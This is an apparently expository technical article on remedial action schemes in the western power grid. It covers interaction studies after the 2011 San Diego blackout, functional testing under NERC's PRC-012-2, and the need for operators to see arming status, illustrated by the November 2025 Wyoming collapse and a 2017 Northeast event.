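Southern California Edison (SCE) owned the San Onofre scheme but had done no coordination studies, which test how a scheme's operation would affect the grid, other schemes and protection. SCE did not know that the scheme would also shut down both of the plant's nuclear units. The units stayed connected to the northern side, but their turbines sped up briefly when the lines opened, and the turbine controls tripped the units.

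This scheme did more damage than the S Line scheme. According to FERC and NERC's simulations, San Diego and Baja California would have kept their power if the scheme had not operated, with only minor overloads near San Onofre. A false operation could also have caused a voltage collapse by opening Path 44 when San Diego's load was above 3,500 MW, even with every other line in service. The load exceeded that level for 851 hours in 2010, about a tenth of the year.

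Operators could not account for the scheme because nobody was monitoring its trigger. CAISO, the California grid operator, saw that Path 44 was above its 2,500 MW limit and believed it had 30 minutes to reduce the flow. It called on generators that needed 10 to 20 minutes to start. SDG&E later estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 MW of customers within two and a half minutes, but nobody instructed it to do so.

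### The regional definition

Until 1 October 2011, WECC's definition of RAS was narrower than NERC's and left out several of WECC's own scheme classes, including Safety Nets and Local Area Protection Schemes (LAPS). FERC and NERC found that WECC had therefore not reviewed every scheme that met NERC's definition.

The San Onofre scheme was classed as a Safety Net. SCE believed that this exempted it from study and never submitted it to WECC's review subcommittee. The S Line scheme was classed as a LAPS and was not periodically assessed. WECC's definition has included both classes since that October.

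A broader definition alone might not have been enough. WECC's 2009 guideline already called for a review of any Safety Net whose unintended operation would cause cascading. The San Onofre scheme probably met that condition at high load, but SCE would have had to study the scheme to find out.

FERC (2015) later approved the last of six settlements over the blackout, which required WECC to pay a civil penalty of $16 million.

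### Which present requirements would have caught these faults

The unified RAS definition now covers both schemes. R4.1.2 of PRC-012-2 also requires the Planning Coordinator to check every five years for adverse interactions with other schemes and with protection and control systems. This requirement includes limited impact schemes, the class that a surviving LAPS like the S Line scheme would have joined.

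| Fault in 2011 | Most relevant present requirement | Would it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had studied the San Onofre scheme | RAS definition and R4 | Yes |
| A false operation at San Onofre could black out San Diego | R4.1.4 | Yes, if a single malfunction could cause it |
| The San Onofre scheme would shut down the nuclear units | R4.1.2 | Only if the study included the turbine controls |
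| The S Line settings did not match the transformer's protection | R4.1.2 | Probably |
| Tripping the Mexican generators would overload Path 44 further | R4.1.2 | Only if the study covered a badly weakened grid |
| The S Line scheme may have outlived its purpose | R4.1.1 | Probably |
| The Coachella Valley relays left operators too little time | None in PRC-012-2 | No |
| Operators were not watching the 8,000 A trigger | None in PRC-012-2 | No |

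These checks may come years after a scheme enters service, though. Both schemes were already in service in 2011, and PRC-012-2 allowed until the start of 2026 for the first evaluation of existing schemes.

R4.1.2 is especially important because the tests for limited impact schemes cover only failure to operate and inadvertent operation. The S Line scheme contributed to the 2011 blackout by operating as designed, so a planner who applied only those tests could have overlooked the danger.

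The Imperial Irrigation District had set the relays on its Coachella Valley transformers to trip at 127% of normal rating, although the emergency rating was 110%. Losing the 500 kV line raised the load to 130%, and both transformers tripped within 40 seconds. The version of PRC-023 then in force, NERC's standard on how much load relays must allow, called for a setting of at least 150% of the nameplate rating. But nobody treated these transformers as part of the Bulk Electric System, because their low-voltage side was only 92 kV. FERC and NERC suggested that owners consider using the same margin for such transformers.

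The Reliability Coordinator's database would now list the San Onofre scheme, but might not include its 8,000 A setting. Poor coordination between companies also remains a problem. During the Wyoming disturbance of November 2025, neighbouring operators held different assumptions about a scheme.

### Searching for interactions

A planner can simulate the outage that triggers a scheme, apply the scheme's action, and compare the new flows, voltages and fault currents with the settings of nearby equipment. If another relay or scheme would act, the planner adds that action at the time it would occur and continues the simulation until nothing more trips.

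Checking for interactions depends on having the right equipment in the model. IID's studies had shown that losing the 500 kV line would not affect the Coachella Valley transformers. The impedances of those transformers also differed by a factor of two between WECC's planning and real-time models, which changed their calculated loading by about 16%. An error of that size can determine whether a simulated relay trips. CAISO's reliability coordination procedure, *PRC-012 Remedial Action Schemes* (2024), requires updated modelling data for every new or modified scheme. CAISO's reliability coordination staff also work with WECC's review subcommittee on schemes that affect more than one Reliability Coordinator.

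The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of schemes, since *n* schemes form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The 282 western schemes that Henneberg and Erwin counted form 39,621 pairs and nearly 3.7 million groups of three, and one more scheme would add 282 pairs. Either scheme in a pair may act first, and the result may depend on the season or on which lines are already out of service.

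Most pairs of schemes are too far apart to affect each other, so planners can screen them by calculating how much each scheme's action changes the measurements that trigger the others. But the events of 2011 show how such a screen could fail. Before the disturbance, Path 44 carried 1,293 MW, or roughly 3,200 A. Adding the 1,100 A from the S Line scheme's generation trip gives 4,300 A, far below the San Onofre trigger. Adding the same 1,100 A to the current after the loss of the 500 kV line gives 7,000 A, and adding it to the current after the Coachella Valley transformers had tripped gives about 7,700 A, still below the trigger. These figures are rough, but they suggest that checking the two schemes alone would not have revealed the interaction.

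Simulating the most serious outages and their consequences, with relay settings included, would probably have been more useful. It would have shown the transformers failing within the first minute of simulated time and led the planner to the later trips. Simpler checks would have found other faults. For example, the planner could have compared the S Line settings with the transformer's protection without simulating a cascade.

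In comments published by CAISO (2021), Pacific Gas and Electric, which then had 51 schemes (1,275 possible pairs), warned that having several in one area increases the risk of adverse interactions, sometimes beyond what planning studies reveal. The company added that new transmission equipment often requires changes to existing schemes, and that planners may have to repeat earlier checks after each change.

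Central control may help with some conflicts. PAC World's *How SCE is Revolutionizing Grid Stability with Centralized Remedial Action Schemes (CRAS)* describes a centralised system that SCE uses in an area where many remote wind and solar plants share a few transmission corridors. In principle, a central controller could keep two schemes from relying on the same generator, much as the Jim Bridger controller subtracts generation it has already tripped. However, it would also make more schemes depend on the same equipment and software. It could coordinate only the schemes connected to it, and the S Line and San Onofre schemes belonged to different companies.

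More checking is likely to be needed. Fan and colleagues attribute the growth of schemes in the West to rising demand for power and the difficulty of building new lines, and Levitt and colleagues want grid companies to use more schemes to connect power plants and large customers quickly. Changing flows can also make old studies unreliable. Utility Dive reports that CAISO's reliability coordination staff have begun working with WECC on whether to change the WECC-1 scheme, now that more power flows from south to north.

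## Functional testing of the whole scheme

In a functional test, the owner feeds the installed equipment signals that imitate a grid condition, such as the loss of a line during heavy flow, and checks that the scheme chooses the right action and sends the command in time. R8 of PRC-012-2 requires such a test at least every six full calendar years, or every twelve for a limited impact scheme.

### What component maintenance misses

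Another NERC standard, PRC-005, already requires owners to maintain relays, batteries, communication equipment and trip circuits. It deals with one component at a time and does not cover the programmable controllers that run many schemes. While NERC was drafting R8, the American Transmission Company asked it to put the new test into PRC-005 so that one standard would hold all the maintenance rules. NERC declined. *Consideration of Comments* (2015), NERC's replies to the industry, explains that PRC-005 verifies each component's ability to operate, whereas R8 concentrates on logic and control.

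NERC gives the example of a line relay that measures power flow and sends the reading to a programmable controller. PRC-005 covers the relay's ability to measure, so the functional test doesn't need to repeat that check. The test has to show that the reading reaches the controller and that the controller processes it and produces the right output. If the scheme depends on a signal going back to the relay, the test covers that path too.

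Suppose the plant with two 1,000 MW lines is exporting 1,400 MW. The relay measures this correctly, but a programming error makes the controller divide the reading by ten, so it uses 140 MW and never arms the scheme. The relay and the channel would both pass their maintenance checks, and the controller would run without an alarm. A functional test would expose the error because the scheme would stay unarmed at a simulated 1,400 MW.

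The test has to use the settings and logic that are in service, because a laboratory copy of the program would not include a setting changed at the substation. Years in service without operating are poor evidence that a scheme works. WECC's *Installing and Maintaining Protective Relay Systems* notes that most relay systems never have to operate and so are never proven in service.

### From the factory to the substation

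None of the nine requirements in PRC-012-2 explicitly calls for a test before a scheme first enters service. R8 sets only a maximum interval between tests. The owner must, however, describe its testing process in the Attachment 1 file. Dominion, a Virginia utility, wanted to drop that item because the details may not exist at the design stage, but NERC kept it so that the Reliability Coordinator could review the plan. A coordinator could presumably also make a successful test a condition of approval.

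PacifiCorp followed the usual stages of testing when it added wind farms to the Jim Bridger scheme. The company has a replica of one of the scheme's two sets of controllers, connected to a simulator that takes the place of the grid. Engineers ran the 130 test cases for the new logic on this replica and checked the event records after each one. Some of the cases came from the original scheme, and engineers converted those files to the new format. Rerunning old cases helps show whether new logic has broken something that used to work.

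Shah and colleagues do not say how many of the cases led to changes in the logic. They also do not give measured response times, whereas Miller and colleagues timed the original controller. A replica with only one set cannot reproduce disagreements between the two sets.

The supplier then demonstrated the scheme to the customer in a factory acceptance test, which is done before installation. The two companies had to do this remotely because of the pandemic, and it took longer than normal.

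At the site, crews upgraded one set while the other, still running the old logic, protected the grid. They ran some of the prepared cases on the upgraded set and then put it in monitoring mode, in which engineers checked its calculations and decisions before relying on it. Once it was in service, crews upgraded the second set the same way. Both sets were briefly out of service while staff upgraded the operators' display system. The work took four weeks.

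Monitoring mode exposes a scheme to real measurements, including errors that a simulator may leave out, but engineers have to wait for events. Idaho Power's replacement scheme ran in parallel for six months before going live in November 2009. *Idaho Power RAS A Dynamic Remedial Action Case Study*, which summarizes the supplier's account, describes the scheme's performance as perfect. At Jim Bridger's rate of 0.8 faults a week, six months would include about 21 faults, and two weeks only one or two. Few would be the severe faults for which the scheme matters most, so engineers still need simulated cases.

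### End-to-end and segmented tests

An end-to-end test follows a simulated event through the whole scheme, from the sensors to the final action. It gives the most direct evidence, but NERC accepts that it may not be feasible for many schemes. For example, operators may be unable to release all the equipment at once, or several companies may own different parts. The owner can then test the scheme in segments, as long as the tests cover every segment.

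The segments should overlap. The two-line scheme could have three:

| Segment | Where the test signal enters | Where technicians check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Relay inputs at the line's substation | Flow and line status inside the controller's logic |
| Decision | The controller's communication port | Trip command at the plant's receiving relay |
| Action | Input of the plant's receiving relay | The generator's circuit breaker |

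The first two tests both cover the connection between the controller's port and its logic. Without this overlap, the first test might end at the port and the second might begin with values typed directly into the logic. If a programmer had assigned line A's status to line B's input, the scheme could then pass both tests and still respond to the wrong outage. The second and third tests overlap at the plant's receiving relay.

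Testing a scheme in segments makes its total response time harder to measure. Each segment could meet its share of the time budget while the complete scheme ran late, because a signal may wait briefly between segments. For instance, if a controller reads its inputs every four milliseconds and the tester starts timing when it reads them, the test misses a delay of up to four milliseconds. Testers can avoid this by starting each measurement exactly where the previous one ended.

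IEEE C37.233, *Guide for Power System Protection Testing* (2023), covers both end-to-end tests and special protection schemes. According to the 2009 edition, which NERC quotes, a test plan should include inputs, outputs, communication, logic and timing, and the test coordinator should know the scheme's purpose, where to isolate it and how to return it to normal.

### Tests across distant substations

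To test a scheme end to end across several substations, technicians have to simulate the same event at every site. They load matching signals into test sets and use satellite clocks to start the sets simultaneously. If the signals at one end of a line start 50 milliseconds late, the controller may receive a report of an open breaker from one end and normal current from the other. It may then reject the event, and engineers could spend hours looking for a fault in the scheme when the error was in the test's timing. Recorders at all the sites use the same time reference, so engineers can calculate the time from the simulated outage to the trip command.

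The test signals must also satisfy the scheme's detection logic. According to PAC World, Southern California Edison's centralised scheme treats a line as open only if its breakers are open and carry no current, or if protective relays have issued a trip. A test that imitated only the breaker contacts would therefore not trigger a scheme that was working correctly.

Technicians normally block the final trip so that the test does not disconnect a running generator or customers. They can open a test switch just before the breaker's trip coil and check that the command arrives there. This leaves the coil and the breaker untested, so they need another test that starts before the switch and ends with the breaker opening. A planned generator shutdown is a good time for this second test. Where two breakers connect a generator to the substation, technicians may be able to open one at a time while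 the generator keeps running.

*Erkios* (2015), by Oleas Chávez, Bakken and colleagues, describes a permanent system for testing whole schemes, designed because schemes often go many years after installation without such a test. In each substation with sensors, a switch replaces the real measurement with a false one. A central computer coordinates the substations, and another switch diverts the trip command before it reaches the breaker. The team built only a software prototype, which did not yet have a planned timer to restore the real measurements if the test network failed. Without that timer, a failure during a test could leave the scheme working from false data.

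Southern California Edison's older schemes were difficult to test manually. In their 2009 slides, *Centralized Remedial Action Scheme*, Arons, Wen and Falk list "intermittent manual testing" among the schemes' features, along with a lack of event records, which made failures hard to explain. Mackiewicz, in *Using and Securing Routable GOOSE for Wide Area Protection*, says such schemes are hard to test because they have complex logic in relays that are far apart.

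The company's centralised scheme keeps its logic at two control centres, where engineers can run simulated cases with automated procedures. *Case Study of Mission-Critical Smart Grid Remedial Action Schemes Via Ethernet* (Dolezilek, 2010) reports tests at the company in which messages travelled up to 460 miles (740 km). Remedial action followed detection in well under the benchmark of 50 milliseconds, compared with 80 to 100 milliseconds for the older schemes in the slides. These results are good evidence about speed but weaker evidence about errors in the logic. In their account of the scheme for PAC World, the company's engineers do not give the number of cases they run or the faults they have found.

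### What restarts the test clock

If a single deadline covered the whole scheme, testing it in segments could leave a long gap between tests of the same segment. For example, an owner could test segment A in year 1 and segment B in year 5, completing the first round and restarting the interval. The owner could then test B again in year 6 and leave A until year 10, nine years after its previous test. ISO New England, Consolidated Edison and the Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC) all raised this problem, and NPCC wanted every segment tested in the same calendar year. NERC instead set a separate deadline for each segment, counted from that segment's last successful test.

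An owner can also count a correct operation during a real disturbance as a test, but only of the segments that operated. Suppose the owner of the two-line scheme tests every segment in 2027. In 2030 lightning disconnects line A while the plant is exporting 1,200 MW, and the scheme correctly trips unit 1. The owner can then count the segments that operated as tested in 2030, while the others still have a test date of 2027.

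| Segment | Did it operate in 2030? | Next test due by the end of |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of a line A outage | Yes | 2036 |
| Detection of a line B outage | No | 2033 |
| Controller | Yes, for one case | 2036 |
| Trip path to unit 1 | Yes | 2036 |
| Trip paths to units 2 to 5 | No | 2033 |

These dates are based on a literal reading of "six full calendar years" as six complete January-to-December years after the year of the test, so the actual interval can approach seven years.

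Counting the 2030 event as a full test of the controller is questionable. The event used only one row of the arming table, and full credit would let the owner go from 2027 to 2036 without testing the others. NERC does not specify how much of a controller's logic must operate for an event to count as a test. A cautious owner would take credit only for the row that was used and test the rest by 2033.

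If a segment fails its test, the owner must submit a corrective action plan and inform the transmission operator, which then informs the Reliability Coordinator. The owner does not have to report a pass, so the coordinator may never learn how many cases the owner tested, although an auditor can ask for the records.

### Why six and twelve years

NERC describes the test intervals as a balance between the resources testing takes and the harm undiscovered faults could do. The August 2015 draft set a six-year interval for every scheme. After industry comments, the drafters allowed twelve years for limited impact schemes because their failures pose little risk to the wider grid. They kept six years for the rest, although some regions had been testing annually. They did not publish a calculation to support either interval.

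NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* (2015) allowed six full calendar years from the effective date for the first tests of ordinary schemes and twelve for limited impact schemes. In the United States, those deadlines fall in December 2026 and December 2032.

A simple calculation shows what the intervals mean for a fault that only a test can reveal. If the fault is equally likely to appear at any point in an interval of *T* years, it stays hidden for *T*/2 years on average. If such faults appear at a low rate of λ per year, the scheme is out of action for about λ*T*/2 of the time. With a 1% chance of a fault each year, the results are:

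| Test interval | Average time a fault stays hidden | Share of time out of action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 0.5% |
| 6 years | 3 years | 3% |
| 12 years | 6 years | 6% |

Testing also takes a scheme out of service. If each test disables the scheme for *d* years, the scheme is out of action for a share of time equal to about λ*T*/2 + *d*/*T*. This share is smallest when *T* = √(2*d*/λ). For a two-day test and the same 1% fault rate, the best interval is a little over one year. The scheme would then be out of action about 1% of the time, compared with 3.1% if the owner tested every six years.

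This calculation leaves out the cost of testing, the chance that a technician trips a generator by mistake or leaves something disconnected, and alarms, which reveal many faults much sooner. These are good reasons to test less often than once a year, but the case for a six-year interval depends on them. An owner with two redundant sets could shorten the exposure at little cost by testing them alternately, one every three years. Each set would still have a six-year interval, but a wrong setting common to both would stay hidden for only a year and a half on average.

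### Cases the test does not cover

A scheme that passes its functional test may still mishandle cases that the owner did not try. If engineers choose 130 combinations of outage and grid condition at random and the scheme handles all of them correctly, they can be 95% confident that it would mishandle no more than about 2.3% of all combinations. With 20,000 combinations, as at Jim Bridger, it could still mishandle about 460. Planners usually choose cases that they expect to be difficult, which is a better way to find known kinds of error, but the 95% confidence figure does not apply to cases chosen that way.

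A single test can miss an intermittent fault. A contact that sticks once in every twenty operations, for example, has a 95% chance of passing. Other faults develop after the test. TCIPG's *In-Field RAS Testing* gives drift in sensor readings as one reason to doubt whether a scheme will still work ten years after installation.

The expected results of a test may also be wrong. The S Line scheme operated at its prescribed settings during the 2011 blackout, so it would probably have passed a functional test the day before. Technicians would have simulated a flow above 269 MW and received the expected command to trip the Mexican generators. An owner can reduce this risk by asking planners to work out the correct actions from current studies before each test, instead of reusing the expected results from the last test.

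## Knowing whether a scheme is armed and able to act

A functional test shows only that a scheme worked on the day of the test. Operators also need to know whether it is currently armed and able to act, because they decide how much power to let flow partly on the assumption that it will act. This live status is covered by rules other than PRC-012-2, such as IRO-010, the NERC standard under which each Reliability Coordinator specifies the data it needs from the companies in its area.

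### What has to be true for a scheme to act

When the plant with two 1,000 MW lines is exporting 1,400 MW, losing a line requires tripping two units. The scheme will trip them only if it is in service, armed at the level now set in its controller, and able to detect the outage. It can detect the outage only if the relays monitoring the line work and nothing blocks their signals.

The computer models in control rooms may represent the scheme as available even when it is not. Operators use software called real-time contingency analysis, which starts from the latest measurements, simulates the loss of each important line or generator in turn, and warns them if any loss would break a limit. For a line covered by a RAS, the software has to simulate the scheme as well. If the model includes the example scheme tripping two units, the software calculates 1,000 MW on the remaining line and gives no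 warning, but the line would carry 1,400 MW if the scheme were unarmed.

The opposite error, leaving a working scheme out of the model, is safer. But the model then shows an overload that the scheme would have relieved, and operators may cut generation unnecessarily.

### Why operators disarm a scheme on purpose

A scheme that trips generators when a line opens usually responds the same way whether lightning or an operator opened it. If an operator opened one of the example plant's lines so a crew could work on it while exports were at 1,400 MW, the armed scheme would trip two units. Restarting them costs money, and a technician may have to go to the station and reset them by hand.

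The operator can avoid this by first reducing exports to 1,000 MW. The scheme then disarms itself, and the remaining line can carry the flow. Raising the arming level to 1,500 MW also prevents the trip, but it leaves 1,400 MW on the remaining line, 40% above its limit. That is safe only if a study of present conditions shows that the grid needs neither the out-of-service line nor the scheme's action, for instance because cold weather has raised the remaining line's rating.

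At Aeolus in Wyoming, PacifiCorp combined a raised arming level with such a study. According to WECC and NERC, operators preparing to switch out a line usually began by raising the arming level above the present flow, which was consistent with the scheme's manual. They then ran contingency analysis, which now showed how the grid would respond without the scheme. If a problem appeared, they reduced generation in the simulation until it went away, then reduced real generation by the same amount before opening the line.

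This procedure is reasonable in principle because it replaces a sudden trip of whole wind farms with a planned reduction, which may be smaller. But while the level is raised, the scheme can't make up for a mistake in the study. The raised level also disarmed the Aeolus scheme for every element it monitored, so it would not have responded to an accidental loss of the other 500 kV line.

### The morning of 13 November 2025

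Wyoming generates about twelve times as much energy as it uses. Two 500 kV lines from Aeolus, one to Clover and one to Anticline, carry much of the surplus to customers elsewhere. PacifiCorp planned to take the Clover line out of service for about an hour from 08:00 so crews could switch two reactors (coils that hold down a line's voltage). Seven 230 kV lines in the area were already out for maintenance.

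PacifiCorp delayed the Clover outage until noon because staff needed at one remote substation could not be there earlier. The delay invalidated the previous day's studies, which had examined the outage only at the wind generation forecast for 08:00. The forecast for noon was more than 1,000 MW higher.

The delay also made the outage overlap with work by the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that owns lines nearby. The area had two Reliability Coordinators. RC West, which CAISO runs, covered PacifiCorp, and Southwest Power Pool (SPP) covered the federal lines. RC West calculated that PacifiCorp would have to cut wind generation by about 820 MW, from 3,300 MW, if both outages went ahead. The federal agency then had trouble with its equipment and returned it to service at 11:56. RC West told PacifiCorp that it could hold off on the reduction.

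News From The States' *Wyoming authorities call on Rocky Mountain Power to explain role* attributes the missing reduction to confusion over whether the federal work would go ahead, but that only partly explains it. The studies behind the reduction mostly addressed overloads on a 115 kV line, and ending the federal outage removed most of that concern. PacifiCorp was relying on its contingency analysis to answer a separate question, whether the voltage at Aeolus could hold without the Clover line.

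At 12:20 RC West called PacifiCorp and asked whether it still planned to take the line out. PacifiCorp said it would do so soon. RC West did not mean the call as permission and expected a cut in wind generation first, while PacifiCorp believed no cut was needed. They did not speak again before the switching.

### Three analyses of the same grid

By then PacifiCorp had raised the arming level. The three organisations were watching much the same grid, but their models treated the scheme differently:

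| Organisation | Scheme in its analysis | Result before the switching | Why the result did not stop the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCorp | Unarmed | A solution with 450 kV at the Aeolus 500 kV substation | The software raised no alarm |
| RC West | Tripped no generation | Very low voltages, then no solution | Staff doubted the result |
| SPP | Available | No problem | SPP could not see the arming status |

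RC West's analysis gave the best warning. The first run after PacifiCorp changed the setting showed that losing the Clover line would push voltage at Anticline below its low emergency limit. Staff noticed that the simulation tripped no wind generation, but had no reason to think that the scheme was unarmed. When the arming status changed, a white box on their display went from solid to empty, which was easy to miss. There was no alarm, the outage notes did not mention the change, and PacifiCorp did not phone about it.

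They also had reason to distrust the software. In the previous two months it had failed to solve contingencies in this area about 64 times, and offline studies of those failures had found no real problem. An engineer ran another offline study that morning and got a solution, but was not satisfied with it and planned to investigate further. In the last run before the switching, the software could not solve the loss of the Clover line. Such a failure can come from a numerical problem alone, but it often means that the voltage would collapse.

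SPP's model included the scheme but received no signal of its arming status. SPP assumed the scheme was available unless RC West reported otherwise, and RC West did not know anything had changed. In SPP's simulation, the scheme tripped a suitable amount of wind generation and the grid stayed within its limits.

PacifiCorp knew that the scheme was unarmed, but errors in its software hid the danger. A voltage of 450 kV at Aeolus would normally have violated the low-voltage limit, but nobody had enabled the voltage alarms for these substations when they entered service in 2020. Wrong settings also kept the software from properly monitoring the loss of the Clover line.

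Even 450 kV was too optimistic, because 43% of the generators in PacifiCorp's model had no curve limiting their reactive power or were not set to respect it. Suppose a generator can supply at most 100 Mvar (the unit of reactive power), but holding the voltage up would take 180 Mvar. A model without the limit assumes the generator supplies all 180 Mvar and calculates a healthy voltage, whereas the real generator stops at 100 Mvar and the voltage falls.

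RC West's analysis showed the danger, but RC West did not know the scheme's status. The company knew the status, but the danger was not visible in its own analysis. A telephone call about the new setting would have explained the low voltages to RC West. RC West might then have taken them more seriously, though it is impossible to tell from the record what its staff would have done.

### The collapse

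At 12:43:34 PacifiCorp's operator opened the breaker that connected the Clover line to Aeolus. The remaining lines needed more reactive power than the area could supply, and in 344 milliseconds the voltage at Aeolus fell from its normal value to about 28% of that value. The relays on the Anticline line disconnected the line because of the very low voltage, as designed. Thirteen more lines opened in the next 279 milliseconds.

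This cut off northeastern Wyoming and part of South Dakota from the rest of the western grid. The island had about 4,500 MW of generation but only about 1,000 MW of load, so the generators sped up. Frequency at the Dave Johnston coal plant reached 62.76 Hz, and the island collapsed within six seconds of the switching.

The disturbance disconnected 33 transmission lines, about 1,120 MW of load and about 4,853 MW of generation, although the companies' separate generation figures add up to nearly 5,000 MW. More than 250,000 customers lost power, some for as long as nine and a half hours. The lost generation was about 120% of the largest loss the western interconnection is planned to withstand.

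The Aeolus scheme was disarmed rather than defective. It tripped nothing because PacifiCorp had set its arming level above the flow. WECC and NERC do not claim that an armed scheme would have prevented the collapse. SPP's analysis gives some reason to think that tripping wind generation would have helped, but contingency analysis normally calculates where the grid settles, and doesn't show whether a trip would come soon enough when voltage is falling this fast. WECC and NERC's findings do support a criticism of the procedure, because they list as a contributing cause PacifiCorp's policy of avoiding a RAS trip so that nobody would have to reset generators by hand.

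Operators could not have served as a backup either, since less than a second passed between the switching and the separation of the grid.

### An armed scheme that could not detect its trigger

On 10 August 2017, a correctly armed scheme at a Northeast utility that NERC does not name failed to act. The cause was a small auxiliary relay that copies the position of a disconnect switch to other equipment.

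The utility was replacing that switch on a 500 kV line and had built a temporary bypass around it to keep the line in service for the month the work would take. A technician wanted the protective relays to treat the switch as closed during the work. The technician believed the switch was open, as it usually is during a line outage, and reversed the auxiliary relay. But the replacement crew had asked for the switch to be closed, so reversing the relay made the closed switch look open, and nobody checked the switch or the labels on the relay.

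The false position enabled protection for the short stretch of conductor between the line's breakers and the switch. This protection treats a large current as a fault, because hardly any current should flow there when the switch is open. One second later, the false position also disabled the scheme's detection of an outage on that line. The scheme was designed to do this, presumably because a line with an open disconnect switch is already out of service, and later breaker movements at its end should not trip anything. The utility's staff normally received no indication that detection of a contingency had stopped.

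The line returned to service in the early hours. By midday the flow on it had risen high enough to look like a fault, and the protection opened its breakers. The scheme was then armed to trip three other lines, some generation and several large industrial customers, which the Reliability Coordinator assessed as correct for the conditions. But the scheme did not detect the outage. One of the lines it should have tripped stayed connected for 58 seconds, until overvoltage protection opened it. A large part of the utility's system separated from the grid, generators tripped, customers lost power, and one small pocket stayed energized on local generation.

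The two events compare as follows:

| State | Aeolus, November 2025 | Northeast, August 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| In service | Yes | Yes |
| Armed | No, because PacifiCorp had raised the arming level | Yes |
| Able to detect its trigger | No fault reported | No, because of the auxiliary relay |
| What control rooms knew | PacifiCorp knew that it was unarmed, but neither coordinator did | Staff had no indication that detection was disabled |

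Functional tests are unlikely to have prevented either failure. The Aeolus scheme could have passed a test that morning, before PacifiCorp changed the setting. The northeastern scheme lost its ability to detect the outage only hours before it failed, and its next regular test might have been years away.

A scheme's status can also stay hidden because of an administrative mistake. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* describes an outage on 30 November 2016 that affected part of Bonneville's Boundary scheme. The instructions called for a 650 MW limit on the group of lines carrying the power, but the dispatcher applied it to the power station. The limit on those lines therefore stayed at 1,300 MW, and the scheme ran in a degraded state. Bonneville had also left the scheme off a list that fed its outage reporting system, so the Reliability Coordinator received no report.

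### Status signals that operators can use

After the Wyoming disturbance, RC West decided to give certain changes in RAS status its highest alarm priority. It also set out to improve the Aeolus display, which would show the scheme's status, the flows, the arming threshold and the amount of generation armed to trip.

Operators need the threshold and the flow to interpret an "unarmed" signal, which has more than one meaning. An automatically armed scheme disarms itself whenever the flow drops below the threshold, which is harmless and may happen several times a day. If every disarming sounded an alarm, operators would probably learn to ignore the alarm, much as RC West's staff had learned to doubt the unsolved contingencies.

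A better alarm might compare the flow with the arming level from the planners' studies, stored separately from the level set in the controller. In the two-line example, the studied level is 1,000 MW. If an operator sets the controller to 1,500 MW and exports are 1,400 MW, the alarm would sound because the flow is above the studied level and the scheme is unarmed. It would not sound at 900 MW. Owners can change arming levels without a new review, so the alarm would also draw attention to an unreported change.

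After the 2017 event, NERC advises utilities to consider an alarm for any contingency whose detection is blocked by some means other than the scheme's master blocking control, and the utility agreed to explore one for critical equipment. Ordinary maintenance could set off many of these alarms too, because properly taking a line out of service also blocks its detection. Comparing the disconnect switch's reported position with the power flow on the line would separate the two cases. On the morning of 10 August, the auxiliary relay showed an open switch while the line was carrying power, and a program that checked for this contradiction could have reported it hours before the failure.

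Black Hills Energy, which supplies western South Dakota, had a similar contradiction on its display after the Wyoming collapse. The display showed lines as in service if their breakers were closed. Most breakers in its northern network had stayed closed when the network lost all power, so the dead lines still appeared to be in service. When PacifiCorp re-energised the network at 13:00 without warning, Black Hills did not immediately notice, partly because of the display and partly because it had a long queue of alarms from the collapse. WECC and NERC recommend that companies look for equipment whose status comes from a single measurement and add another source where they can, such as voltage alongside breaker position.

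Status signals can also go stale. RC West's data link from SPP failed at 12:20 and stayed down for 64 minutes, during which some values on RC West's screens stopped updating. The Aeolus signal did not depend on that link, but a similar failure on another link could leave a scheme marked as armed after someone had disarmed it. Displays should therefore show each signal's age as well as its value.

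### Keeping control-room models consistent

WECC and NERC ask companies and coordinators to model changes in RAS status consistently, and to agree on what information they will exchange and how. SPP wants live data on the Aeolus scheme's status and arming thresholds. It is also exploring a tool that would show how much power the area can safely transfer with and without the scheme active.

Calculating the cases with and without the scheme is useful even when the status signal is missing. Suppose the example grid passes at 1,400 MW with the scheme and fails without it. An operator who sees both results knows that the present flow depends on the scheme, and can call its owner to confirm that it is armed. The drawback is the amount of computing, because each additional scheme doubles the number of combinations, and five schemes have 32. Coordinators could reasonably limit the calculations to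 the one or two schemes closest to a planned outage.

PacifiCorp already had the right status, however, so better exchange of status data would not have corrected its model. The company now plans to check its generators' reactive limits against manufacturers' data and field tests, and to review its alarm settings periodically. It also intends to require that planned switching on critical lines be studied offline shortly beforehand, using the conditions at that time. PacifiCorp has to correct the reactive limits first, because a study that used the same wrong limits would probably repeat the error.

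### Rules for deliberate disarming

RC West had rules about scheme status before the disturbance. CAISO's *Outage Review and Coordination* (2024) already called for a check of the next day's planned outages that covered unexpected changes to RAS. But PacifiCorp raised the arming level on the day itself, in preparation for switching, so a check the day before might not have revealed it.

CAISO's *Notification Requirements for Real-Time Events* (2026), in force since 6 March, requires the company operating the grid to telephone or message RC West about any manual change to a scheme's arming criteria, planned or not. The company must also give notice of a scheme's forced and urgent outages, and of the start and end of a planned outage if it affects the scheme's definition or settings and no automatic data link is available.

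The company must give this notice "as soon as practicable", which does not clearly mean before the change. If it calls ten minutes after an operator disarms a scheme, the line may already have opened. Other changes made on the same day narrow this gap. CAISO's *Notification of revised RC West operating procedures RC0130, RC0310, RC0320 and RC0410* (2026) announced clearer rules on when a company needs verbal approval from RC West before starting a planned outage. If such a rule had applied to the Clover line, PacifiCorp and RC West could not have left the 12:20 call with different ideas about whether the switching could begin. In April, CAISO's *Notification of revised RC West operating procedure RC0320* (2026) added a list of equipment whose outages need advance approval.

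RC West also changed how its staff handle results they doubt. If the analysis suggests that the grid could not survive the next loss, and staff cannot show within 15 minutes that the result is wrong, they now begin preliminary measures short of disconnecting customers. Previously, a history of false warnings could justify waiting. The new rule will cause some unnecessary reductions in generation, perhaps many if the software keeps failing as often as it did before the disturbance. RC West must therefore also repair the models behind the false warnings, and it has committed to reviewing persistent ones periodically. In July, CAISO's *Notification of revised RC West operating procedures RC0310 and RC0460* (2026) added severe low voltage at several substations to the signs that staff must assess.

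PacifiCorp plans to review its schemes so that operators no longer rely on raising arming limits by hand. It could require operators to reduce generation until the flow drops below the normal arming level, which would lose some wind output but keep the scheme ready for other outages. It could also build a control that blocks only the line about to be switched. This would interfere less with the rest of the scheme, but the 2017 event shows that a block on one line can easily go unnoticed. The control would therefore need its own alarm, and preferably a timer that removes the block if an operator forgets it.

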